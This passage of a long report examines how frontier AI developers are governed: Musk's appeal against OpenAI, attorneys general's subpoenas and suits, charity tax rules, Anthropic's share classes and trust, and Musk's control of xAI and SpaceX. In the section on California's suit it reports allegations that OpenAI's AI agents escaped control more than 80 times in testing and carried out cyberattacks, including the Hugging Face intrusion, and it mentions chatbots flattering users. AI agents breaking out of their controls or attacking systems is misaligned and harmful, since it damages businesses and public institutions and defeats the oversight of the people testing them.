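Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He could not appeal immediately because his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft are still before Gonzalez Rogers, and a party normally has to wait until the whole case ends. On 19 May he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which federal procedure allows if there is "no just reason for delay". According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal note that follows the case to August 2026, she had not done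 so and he had not filed a notice of appeal. By then she had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, so the appeal may never happen. A separate xAI appeal against OpenAI, also before the Ninth Circuit, is about trade secrets. Even if Musk won an appeal on timing, he would still have to prove the breach.

A three-year limit suits a sudden theft better than a gradual change of purpose, because a donor who waits to see where a series of restructurings leads may lose the right to challenge the first of them. The limit also protects defendants from an opponent who holds back a grievance to use later, as OpenAI said Musk had done. California's attorney general has ten years to enforce a charitable trust under section 12596 of the state's Government Code, and Musk's defeat does not bind him.

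### What the attorneys general did with their powers

An attorney general can sue over a charity without having donated to it, but cannot be forced to sue. Musk named California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as a party to his case. According to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025), Bonta asked the court to dismiss him. He cited the Eleventh Amendment, which shields states from most private suits in federal court.

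In April 2025 Bonta also declined to join Musk's lawsuit. He wrote that Musk had not shown how joining would benefit the public, and that Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025). Two months earlier a group led by Musk had offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI. Musk's lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if it kept its nonprofit structure. Bonta had good reason to be wary of a competitor who claimed to speak for the public, but his refusal left him and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings, to protect the public's interest in the charity through their own negotiations with OpenAI.

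Those negotiations are the clearest success of charity supervision in this case. According to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's summary, *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, Jennings reviewed whether the new company's pursuit of profit would dilute the safety mission, and whether the charity would keep control and be treated fairly in the deal. OpenAI had a strong incentive to cooperate because its investor SoftBank could reduce its part of a $40 billion funding round if the restructuring was not complete by the end of 2025, according to Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI's for-profit transition* (2025). A long investigation could therefore have cost OpenAI billions of dollars even if the state never went to court. The two officials obtained conditions on safety and control, but they could no longer use the deadline as leverage once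 the deal closed in October 2025.

In 2026 states turned to consumer law. On 12 June a coalition of 42 attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. It covered advertising, health data, the treatment of children and older people, and chatbots' tendency to flatter users, according to Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. Florida's attorney general had sued earlier that month, naming the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company, but brought the case under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices and under common law. In September Florida also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight more states sued in October over harm to ChatGPT's users.

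The July attack on Hugging Face led to further demands for information. An August subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026), also based on consumer law, defines "OpenAI" to include the Foundation and its board members, so it could cover what the charity's directors knew. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served his own subpoena on September 30, as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity. He said that developers must ensure their models do not carry out cyberattacks during testing or after release (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

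Delaware followed with an investigative subpoena, which its justice department had served on OpenAI by the start of November, a year after clearing the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Jennings, whose office represents the charity's beneficiaries, could ask whether the charity's directors supervised the company as they had promised. A subpoena is not an accusation and does not commit her to using charity law.

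### California's suit against the Foundation and the company

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the charity, OpenAI Foundation, and the company, OpenAI Group PBC, as defendants. It defines them together as "OpenAI" and accuses them jointly of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that the tests were strictly controlled.

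The complaint describes the Hugging Face attack as foreseeable and one of many. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges intrusions into code repositories and foreign government databases that hold health information.

The suit accuses OpenAI of violating California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. It does not claim breach of charitable trust. California argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

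The state wants a court order to change how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Each defendant's penalty could reach $200,000 if the court counted only 80 incidents, a negligible sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The court order would probably matter more, since it could change what OpenAI does before its next test.

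OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions. He told the Associated Press that the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Competitors' similar failures are a fair reason to want industry-wide rules, but they do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own tests. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

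Bonta's choice of law suggests that charity supervision is an awkward way to deal with dangerous conduct. He could have brought both of his present claims against a developer that had no charity. To show that the Foundation's directors had betrayed their purpose, he would have to prove what they knew and why they acted, and courts usually give directors the benefit of the doubt over honest mistakes, whereas a nuisance claim is about the danger itself. Bonta had also accepted the Foundation's structure only a year earlier, so challenging it would raise questions about his own agreement. He has not given up his charity powers, and because the Unfair Competition Law can reach breaches of other laws, he could still argue that OpenAI broke charity law.

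Including the Foundation could still make a difference. A court order against it would bind the body that chooses the company's directors, so those directors could not easily treat safety as the company's business alone. Financial penalties are harder to justify, because paying the state would leave the Foundation less to spend on its charitable work.

The complaint also casts doubt on how much Bonta can learn from the quarterly meetings with managers under his 2025 agreement. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If Bonta, the state's chief charity supervisor, is right, the meetings did not give him the facts he needed about the main danger the charity is supposed to guard against.

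### Tax rules that would change the Foundation

Federal tax law sets the strictest limits on charities that own businesses, but those limits apply mainly to private foundations. Congress introduced them in 1969, after complaints that rich families were using foundations to keep control of companies while giving little to charity.

Section 4943 of the Internal Revenue Code generally stops a private foundation and its insiders, such as major donors and managers, from together holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit is 35% if unrelated people effectively control the company. A foundation that receives a larger holding as a gift normally has five years to reduce it. After that, it owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess, and eventually 200% if it still has not sold.

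The Foundation's 26% of OpenAI's ordinary shares would be too much, but its Class N shares would be a bigger problem. Treasury regulations normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors. Class N appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors, so the Foundation has 100% of the voting stock, and selling ordinary shares would not change that. Congress made an exception in 2018 for foundations that own all of a business and devote all its profits to charity, but the Foundation would not qualify because most of OpenAI's profits belong to other shareholders.

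Under the 5% payout rule in section 4942, the Foundation would have to pay out $8.35 billion a year of its $167 billion in assets. It has promised to spend $1 billion in the year from March 2026, or about 0.6% of those assets.

The Foundation received its new stake only on 28 October 2025, so even this rule would not have required it to spend billions that year. Under the regulations, an asset counts only for the days a foundation holds it, which was 65 days in 2025. If the whole $167 billion had arrived on 28 October, the Foundation would have owed about $1.5 billion for 2025 and had until the end of 2026 to spend it. The full $8.35 billion would first be due for 2026, and the Foundation would have until the end of 2027 to spend it, assuming the shares kept their value.

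Neither rule applies, because the Foundation is a public charity. OpenAI told Bonta in 2025 that its founders had chosen this form because it was the most effective for the mission. Charities usually qualify by showing that at least a third of their support over five years came from the public or from government, and gifts from any one large donor count towards that third only up to a limit. The test counts support rather than assets, so even an enormous rise in the value of the shares it holds does not turn the Foundation into a private foundation. Large dividends might, because investment income counts towards total support but not towards the public's share.

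The Foundation fits poorly in the public charity category. Public charities are exempt from the stricter rules largely because they have to keep many supporters satisfied, whereas almost all of the Foundation's wealth comes from one company. There is a reasonable case for applying the payout rule to the Foundation. Applying the holding rule would do more harm, at least to the arrangement that Bonta and Jennings negotiated, because the Foundation would have to give up its power to appoint the company's directors.

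The Foundation's 26% stake helps it block the removal of directors, but the payout rule could shrink that stake. If the Foundation met the rule by giving away 5% of its shares every year and received no others, it would hold about 15.6% after ten years.

Outsiders generally have no standing to challenge another organisation's tax status, so they cannot make the IRS reclassify the Foundation. The IRS can tax insiders who take more from a public charity than they give in return, and in serious cases it can revoke the charity's exemption. Neither power lets the IRS decide whether OpenAI tests its models safely. Tax law also requires a charity to show its annual return to anyone who asks.

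### Petitions and disclosures to investors

Courts usually don't let members of the public sue charities over how they are run, because a charity that anyone could sue might spend its money on lawyers. Civil-society groups have therefore tried to persuade officials to act for them. In April 2025 more than 50 organisations, led by LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation, petitioned Bonta to investigate OpenAI's plan to remove the charity from control. The petition, which the San Francisco Foundation published, also asked him to transfer OpenAI's charitable assets to independent nonprofits. OpenAI answered that it was "doubling down" on the nonprofit's work, and a month later it announced that the charity would stay in control. The groups got part of what they wanted, but Bonta did not order the transfer, and they could not appeal against his decision.

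They found better evidence in the disclosures that companies make to investors. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file an account of its business with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets. When OpenAI's chip supplier Cerebras did so, its filing disclosed shares held by Altman, Brockman, D'Angelo and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. In a letter to Bonta, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI described the holdings as "evidence of self-dealing", ArcaMax reported.

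The letter cited section 5233 of California's Corporations Code, which sets out how a charity must approve a transaction in which its directors have a material financial interest. The section is hard to apply here because it covers a charity's own transactions, and it is OpenAI's business subsidiary that needs chips. Bonta would have to accept that the section also covers the subsidiary's transactions. Still, through securities law, the coalition had obtained facts that OpenAI's charity had not published.

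OpenAI's stock market listing could reveal more. The company filed confidential paperwork with the SEC in June 2026, and must make its filing public at least 15 days before presenting the shares to investors. The filing must describe significant lawsuits, risks and transactions with insiders. If it is misleading, investors who lose money can sue.

EyesOnOpenAI wants Bonta to act before then. It has asked him to reconsider his 2025 agreement and to check whether the Foundation is independent enough to protect its assets. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, a coalition member, argued in a statement published by the Economic Security Project that the unresolved questions were also a potential liability for OpenAI's investors. That argument might interest the SEC, which accepts tips from anyone. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, and it could be satisfied by a filing disclosing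 that the charity was doing little to control the company.

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, asked a San Francisco judge to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models. They sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harm from the companies' models, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants*. This is probably their basis for standing, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by spending staff time on a threat to its mission. They may still find it hard to win such a broad order. Their argument does not depend on OpenAI's charitable purpose, and they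 make the same argument against four companies that no charity controls.

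## Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and public shareholders

A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the company's directors, and Anthropic's seven founders hold a majority of the votes on almost all other shareholder decisions. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has no parent charity. The public has been able to buy shares since 19 November 2026, when the company listed on Nasdaq. The listing made it much easier for shareholders to sue the directors, but it gave new shareholders no realistic chance of outvoting the founders.

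### Five classes of shares

The prospectus for the listing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), provides for five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes | None |
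| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |

General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Class F is a single share whose number of votes adjusts to stay at 50.1% of the total, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which follows the final prospectus. If Class A has 1,000 votes, Class F has 1,004. If Anthropic then issues another 1,000 Class A shares, Class F rises to 2,008. New shares can therefore dilute every voter except Founder LLC. Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders generally can't affect the result "regardless of how they vote", as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's dual-class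 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

Amazon and Google's Class N shares give them no say over directors, but both companies supply Anthropic with computing power. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) puts the total value of the computing contracts that Anthropic disclosed with these two and five other companies at about $637 billion. Anthropic could not train or run its models without such suppliers, which gives them influence that the share classes do not limit.

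### The founders' votes and their share of the company

Each founder sold some shares in the offering and kept about 3.2% of Class A, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Class A has 49.9% of the general votes, so each holding adds 3.2% × 49.9%, or about 1.6% of all votes. The seven founders therefore have about 11.2% through their own shares. With Class F, their total comes to 61.3%, which leaves 38.7% for everyone else. (These holdings include options and stock awards that the founders may not be able to vote yet, but they make up only about 1% of each founder's total.)

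The founders' claim on Anthropic's profits is much smaller. They kept about 1.67 billion shares between them. Anthropic has placed 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, in a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. On that basis, the founders own about 10%. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at about 2%, and seven stakes of that size would total 14%.

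The gap will widen if each founder keeps their pledge to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. The founders would then own about 2% of the company and still have just over 52% of the general votes, assuming the new owners voted the donated shares. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over Class F.

An ordinary founder has to choose at some point between selling shares and keeping control. Class F removes the need to choose, so the founders can be generous without giving control of the company to whoever buys the shares. But they would also bear only a small part of the loss if they used their votes badly.

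### How seven founders cast one vote

Founder LLC belongs to the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei and five colleagues: Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Each of the seven has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Any four can therefore direct 50.1% of the general votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote on how the share is used.

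Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the members. If the founders cannot agree, Class F votes are generally split in the same proportion as Class A votes, subject to a quorum. For example, if Class A votes 60% to 40% in favour of a proposal while the founders are deadlocked, Class F votes are split the same way and the proposal passes with 60% of the total. Public shareholders could then decide the matter, although the founders would also be voting their own Class A shares.

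This arrangement limits Dario Amodei, who needs the support of three colleagues. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, in The Straits Times, contrasts it with Elon Musk's concentrated power at SpaceX and reports that the group has held together since its members left OpenAI in 2020. The people who can outvote Amodei include his sister and several executives of the company he runs, so they may restrain him without making him accountable to anyone outside.

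If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a further period of 450 days begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The special vote could therefore last for about 18 months after the number of eligible founders falls below three. When only three remain, two of them can normally direct the vote.

Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders will decide general votes, while the trust keeps its right to appoint directors. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This slows down any investor who wants to change the board. If the trust chose four of seven directors and one of the other three seats came up for election each year, an investor who won every election would need three annual meetings to fill those seats, and would still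 have only a minority.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 because it wanted directors to have a reason to side with the public when a decision would have consequences far beyond the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* objects that the public benefit corporation form alone lets directors consider the public's interests without making them directly accountable to the public.

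The trust gained its power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by Anthropic's outside counsel Morley, Berger and Simmerman, explains that the Class T stock would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The stock also entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the company, which gives them time to object but no power to veto those actions.

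Anthropic says that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Investors, regulators and the public don't appoint any of them. Anthropic also says that trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they don't gain from a higher share price. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation, which also chooses a company's directors, owns a large part of that company. But if a body that picks its own successors drifts from its purpose, outsiders may be unable to correct it, and Anthropic takes part in choosing trustees who are supposed to be independent of it.

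The trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October 2026. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works on health in poorer countries. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. Two of the four trustees in office at the listing had served for less than six months.

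The trustees do not run Anthropic and cannot dismiss its chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To remove the chief executive, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace those directors with people who would agree. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but reversed its decision when most of the employees threatened to leave, which suggests that the legal steps might be the easy part. Anthropic's trustees would face a chief executive whose six co-founders also hold senior positions and control most of the general votes.

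The independent trust's right to elect most of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Nasdaq exempts such companies from some of its usual requirements, including having an independent committee nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of its board, on the nominating and governance committee, which gives her a role in choosing candidates for the board.

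### Who can change or abolish the trust

Anthropic had not published the trust's full terms when the early critique *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* appeared. The critique pointed to signs that shareholders could overrule, change or abolish the trust, and argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. That was a reasonable worry, because the trust's power to appoint directors would do little to restrain shareholders if they could easily take it away.

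The price depends on the majority required. For the period before November 2025, Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026) gives an amendment threshold of 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T and some other shares. The other route to an amendment relied on majorities of particular groups of shareholders, including the founders, so the wiki's own check rates the 75% figure as only partly accurate.

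The legal scholars Fried and Reiter compared OpenAI and Anthropic and argued that Anthropic had the better model because a supermajority of its investors could terminate the trust, Fortune (2026) reported. They did not think that Anthropic had resolved the tension between its mission and its investors. The power to terminate the trust could be useful because trustees who choose their own successors might become incompetent or pursue their own aims. OpenAI's investors have no comparable way to end the Foundation's power to appoint directors.

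Fried and Reiter wrote about Anthropic before its listing, and the founders' Class F share has since changed who can act against the trust. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares count only in votes on certain limited matters. Fried and Reiter described a way for investors, who had money at stake, to act against the trust. If Mowshowitz is right, people who work for Anthropic now have one as well.

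Requiring the employees' support would be a real obstacle to founders who wanted to abolish the trust for selfish reasons. Many people join Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and they might refuse. But employees would be a poor safeguard in a dispute between the trust and a popular chief executive. OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against a board with a charitable mission, and many owned shares whose value depended on the outcome.

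Anthropic has also planned for Class T passing to someone who does not share its mission. According to KSL, the company's rules would still require directors to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. Those provisions set out what directors should weigh, but they are weaker than the trust, which can replace directors who weigh it badly.

### What the trust has done

The trust's clearest achievement is its choice of directors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of the board. Anthropic had promised this majority by 2027. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who reviewed the trust's record, answered "kinda" to his own question of whether the trust really elected a majority.

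The trust's advice is harder to assess. It advises Anthropic's leaders on major decisions about the risks and social effects of AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Trustees reportedly receive the company's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the company releases it. They also reportedly advised Anthropic on releasing Mythos, a model the company restricted access to because of its hacking skills.

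The reported advice on Mythos suggests that Anthropic involves the trustees in important decisions, but it doesn't show what would have happened if they had disagreed with management. The evidence about OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is stronger, because its chair said under oath that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Anthropic's trustees may have less reason to object if the company is already cautious, or they may have objected in private. There is no publicly known case in which the trust made Anthropic do something its founders opposed.

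### Insulation from investors

Anthropic defends its structure by arguing that investors may press a company to take risks that could harm other people. It describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It has warned buyers of Class A stock that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests, and that it may delay or give up commercial opportunities for its public purpose. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* notes that the structure also makes a hostile takeover harder. This matters to Anthropic because it worries that the wrong people could gain control of powerful AI.

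After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Anthropic's investors urgently questioned the company's lawyer, Brian Israel, about their own position, according to TIME. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, whereas Anthropic's directors must give shareholders' financial interests some weight, even when a trust with no financial stake has chosen them.

Founder control may not hurt investors either. Lichtenberg cites research by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have gone public in the US since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal voting rights may not have caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies can most easily demand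 them. The comparison also does not measure whether insulated founders take fewer risks with other people's safety, only how shareholders fared.

Investors sometimes push companies to take less risk. The Straits Times mentions Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. For years, Meta had resisted shareholder activists who tried to raise these concerns at its annual meetings. Anthropic's Class F share protects its founders from shareholders who warn of danger as well as from those who want quicker profits.

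Class F does not protect Anthropic from competition. Even if the founders held every vote, they could still feel pressure to release a model before OpenAI or Google does. Mowshowitz observes that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, and that it is willing to slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. He also thinks the prospectus understates both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. A prospectus is written for investors, so its tone may be a poor guide to how the founders would act in a crisis.

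Critics also doubt whether the trustees can judge that kind of decision. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Anthropic says it intends the trust to combine expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in office at the listing come from global health, national security, economics and physics.

This criticism is partly unfair to the trustees. Their main job is to choose capable, independent directors, and someone who has run a central bank or a large charity may do that better than a machine-learning researcher. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security, so he has experience of assessing dangerous technology. But the trustees also have to judge whether the directors they chose are taking a technical danger seriously. Without expertise or staff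 of their own, they would have to rely heavily on what Anthropic tells them.

The board's safety and risk committee does not supply the missing technical knowledge. At the time of the October filing, its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The people at Anthropic best able to assess a model include founders such as Olah, who leads research into how models work internally, and Kaplan, the chief science officer, but the trust and the board are supposed to oversee them. OpenAI's safety committee has more technical knowledge of its own because it includes the researchers Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano.

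### Who can sue the directors

Class A shareholders who cannot win a vote can still sue over how directors balance profit against the public interest. Before the listing, Delaware law would have required them to hold 2% of the company's stock, worth $30 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation KSL reported. After the listing, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 0.00013% of the company. Shareholders can combine their holdings to reach that amount, so 200 people with $10,000 each could bring a case.

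The founders' voting power does not raise this threshold. An advocacy group with a wealthy backer could buy enough stock to ask a judge whether the directors had considered the public at all, though the judge would still apply Delaware's lenient standard for directors. A shareholder who thinks Anthropic has sacrificed too much profit for safety can use the same rule, so the listing also makes it easier to challenge the caution that the trust is supposed to encourage.

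A person without shares cannot bring this claim. If a criminal used Claude to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue Anthropic for negligence, but it could not sue the directors for striking the wrong balance. The trust is a shareholder, but its single Class T share has no claim on profits and no market price, so the trust would probably fall far short of the threshold for suing. If it objected to the directors' decision, it would have to replace them instead.

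### The Public Benefit Fund and the founders' pledges

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds the 846.8 million Class N shares that Anthropic set aside. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, its 5% stake would be worth about $75 billion, more than half the $140.2 billion of equity that the OpenAI Foundation reported at the end of 2025. The Foundation can also appoint OpenAI's directors, whereas Anthropic's fund has no votes. Anthropic has instead given control to the trust, which has no financial stake, so the people who choose the company's directors do not have to worry about the value of a charitable endowment.

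If the fund sells its shares to unaffiliated buyers to pay for its work, the shares will generally convert to Class A and gain votes. Selling all of them would reduce the founders' portion of Class A from about 22% to 20%, but would not affect Class F's 50.1%.

The founders' pledges could be worth even more than the fund. If the seven own 10% of a company worth $1.5 trillion, the 80% they have pledged would be worth about $120 billion. Founders can give shares away and still keep the votes. Dario Amodei has irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charity accounts from which donors recommend grants. Those shares are a tiny part of Class A, but if all the founders did the same with their pledged shares, they would keep nearly all of their 61.3% of the general votes.

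Lichtenberg describes the Public Benefit Fund as Anthropic's own, and its name does not make it independent of the company. Its legal form determines which charity rules, if any, apply to it. A private foundation would have to publish a tax return listing its grants and, under the 5% payout rule, distribute about $3.75 billion a year. A donor-advised fund could keep more private, because the charity that hosts it reports grants without showing which donor's account paid for them. If Anthropic held the money in an ordinary subsidiary, it would not have to file a charity's tax return, and as a listed company it would have to disclose only what securities law requires for investors.

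## xAI and DeepSeek: frontier models under one owner

At Anthropic, any four of the seven founders can direct most of the votes. One person ultimately controls each of two other frontier model developers. Elon Musk controls xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its models.

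### From xAI to SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation. By December it had raised about $135 million. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 from investors including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, and another $6 billion that December. Outside investors paid for much of xAI's growth, but Musk kept control.

xAI gave up its benefit status by May 2024, according to Nevada records that CNBC reported in August 2025. Musk was already suing OpenAI for putting profit before its charitable purpose. The status had been a weak limit, but the contrast with OpenAI is striking. OpenAI's charity needed months of talks with two attorneys general before it could restructure the business, while xAI dropped its public purpose without the public noticing for 15 months.

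xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both mergers as transactions between entities under common control, which means that Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic, one of Grok's competitors. The contract is worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). That comes to $15 billion a year, or about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. SpaceX would lose a great deal of money by cutting Anthropic off, but the decision would ultimately be Musk's.

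### Musk's shares and votes

SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time on 12 June 2026. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Musk had a 48.4% stake on 30 June and has held more than 82% of the votes since the listing, Reuters reported from a regulatory filing. Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX* breaks the stake down, and the share counts in the prospectus show how many votes each part carries:

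| Musk's holding | Number of shares | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class A, in trusts | 849.5 million | 1.3% |
| Class B, in trusts | 3.92 billion | 60.9% |
| Restricted Class B | 1.30 billion | 20.2% |
| Options to acquire Class B | 350 million | None until he uses them |

Musk can already vote his restricted shares, although they vest only if SpaceX meets performance targets and other conditions. Excluding these shares and his options, he owns about 36% of the company. He would still have about 78% of the votes without the restricted shares, so his control does not depend on them.

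Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. Only they can remove those directors, or remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. He can therefore be dismissed only if he votes against himself, as overseers of several investment funds complained in a letter covered by Fortune (2026).

Musk could sell most of his shares and still choose most of the board. Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them, which gives each remaining Class B share more weight in the vote. Other people held about 477 million Class B shares at the listing. If they kept them all, Musk could outvote them with slightly more than that number, which is less than 4% of the company. Some transfers within a family do not trigger the conversion, so control could also pass to relatives without a vote by public shareholders.

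According to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of the prospectus, the company does not need a majority of independent directors because it is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. Its charter also lets Musk own competing businesses and give business opportunities to his other companies without first offering them to SpaceX.

The law professor Chatman (2026) sees the offering as a test of investors' right "to knowingly make a bad bargain". Disclosure is a good answer to shareholders who later complain that they have no influence, since nobody forced them to buy. But it doesn't address complaints from people who use Grok or depend on SpaceX's satellites, because they never agreed to the bargain.

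### Which lawsuits shareholders can still bring

Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares, but he was able to take Musk and the company's directors to trial over Musk's Tesla pay. He brought a derivative suit, which a shareholder files on the company's behalf. Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled the pay award, then worth about $56 billion, in January 2024, and the state's Supreme Court restored it in December 2025. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas about two weeks after the first ruling.

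Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of their shares, for shareholders who bring derivative suits. SpaceX chose the full 3% and expected to have about 13.08 billion shares after the offering, so plaintiffs would need about 392 million shares, worth $53 billion at the offering price of $135. At Anthropic, 200 people with $10,000 of stock each could sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, while a derivative suit at SpaceX would take 5.3 million such shareholders.

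Very few investors could reach the threshold alone. Google's parent, Alphabet, holds 4.2% of the company, or about 551 million shares according to Benzinga's *SpaceX Stock Jumps After Multibillion-Dollar Stakes Revealed* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia holds about 123 million, less than a third of what it would need. Alphabet could sue, but it develops models that compete with Grok, and its interests differ from those of a small investor or a member of the public.

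A plaintiff with enough shares must also meet other requirements, according to Baker Botts' *Corporate Governance Field Guide* (2026). Suppose SpaceX bought another of Musk's companies for twice its value. The plaintiff must have owned shares at the time of the purchase and must keep them throughout the case. Before suing, the plaintiff must ask the board in writing to act and generally wait 90 days. If the board refuses in good faith after a reasonable inquiry, the court dismisses the suit. The plaintiff has to disprove the board's good faith if most of the directors who considered the request were independent; otherwise, the company has to prove it. To win, the plaintiff must also show that a director or officer breached a duty through fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers.

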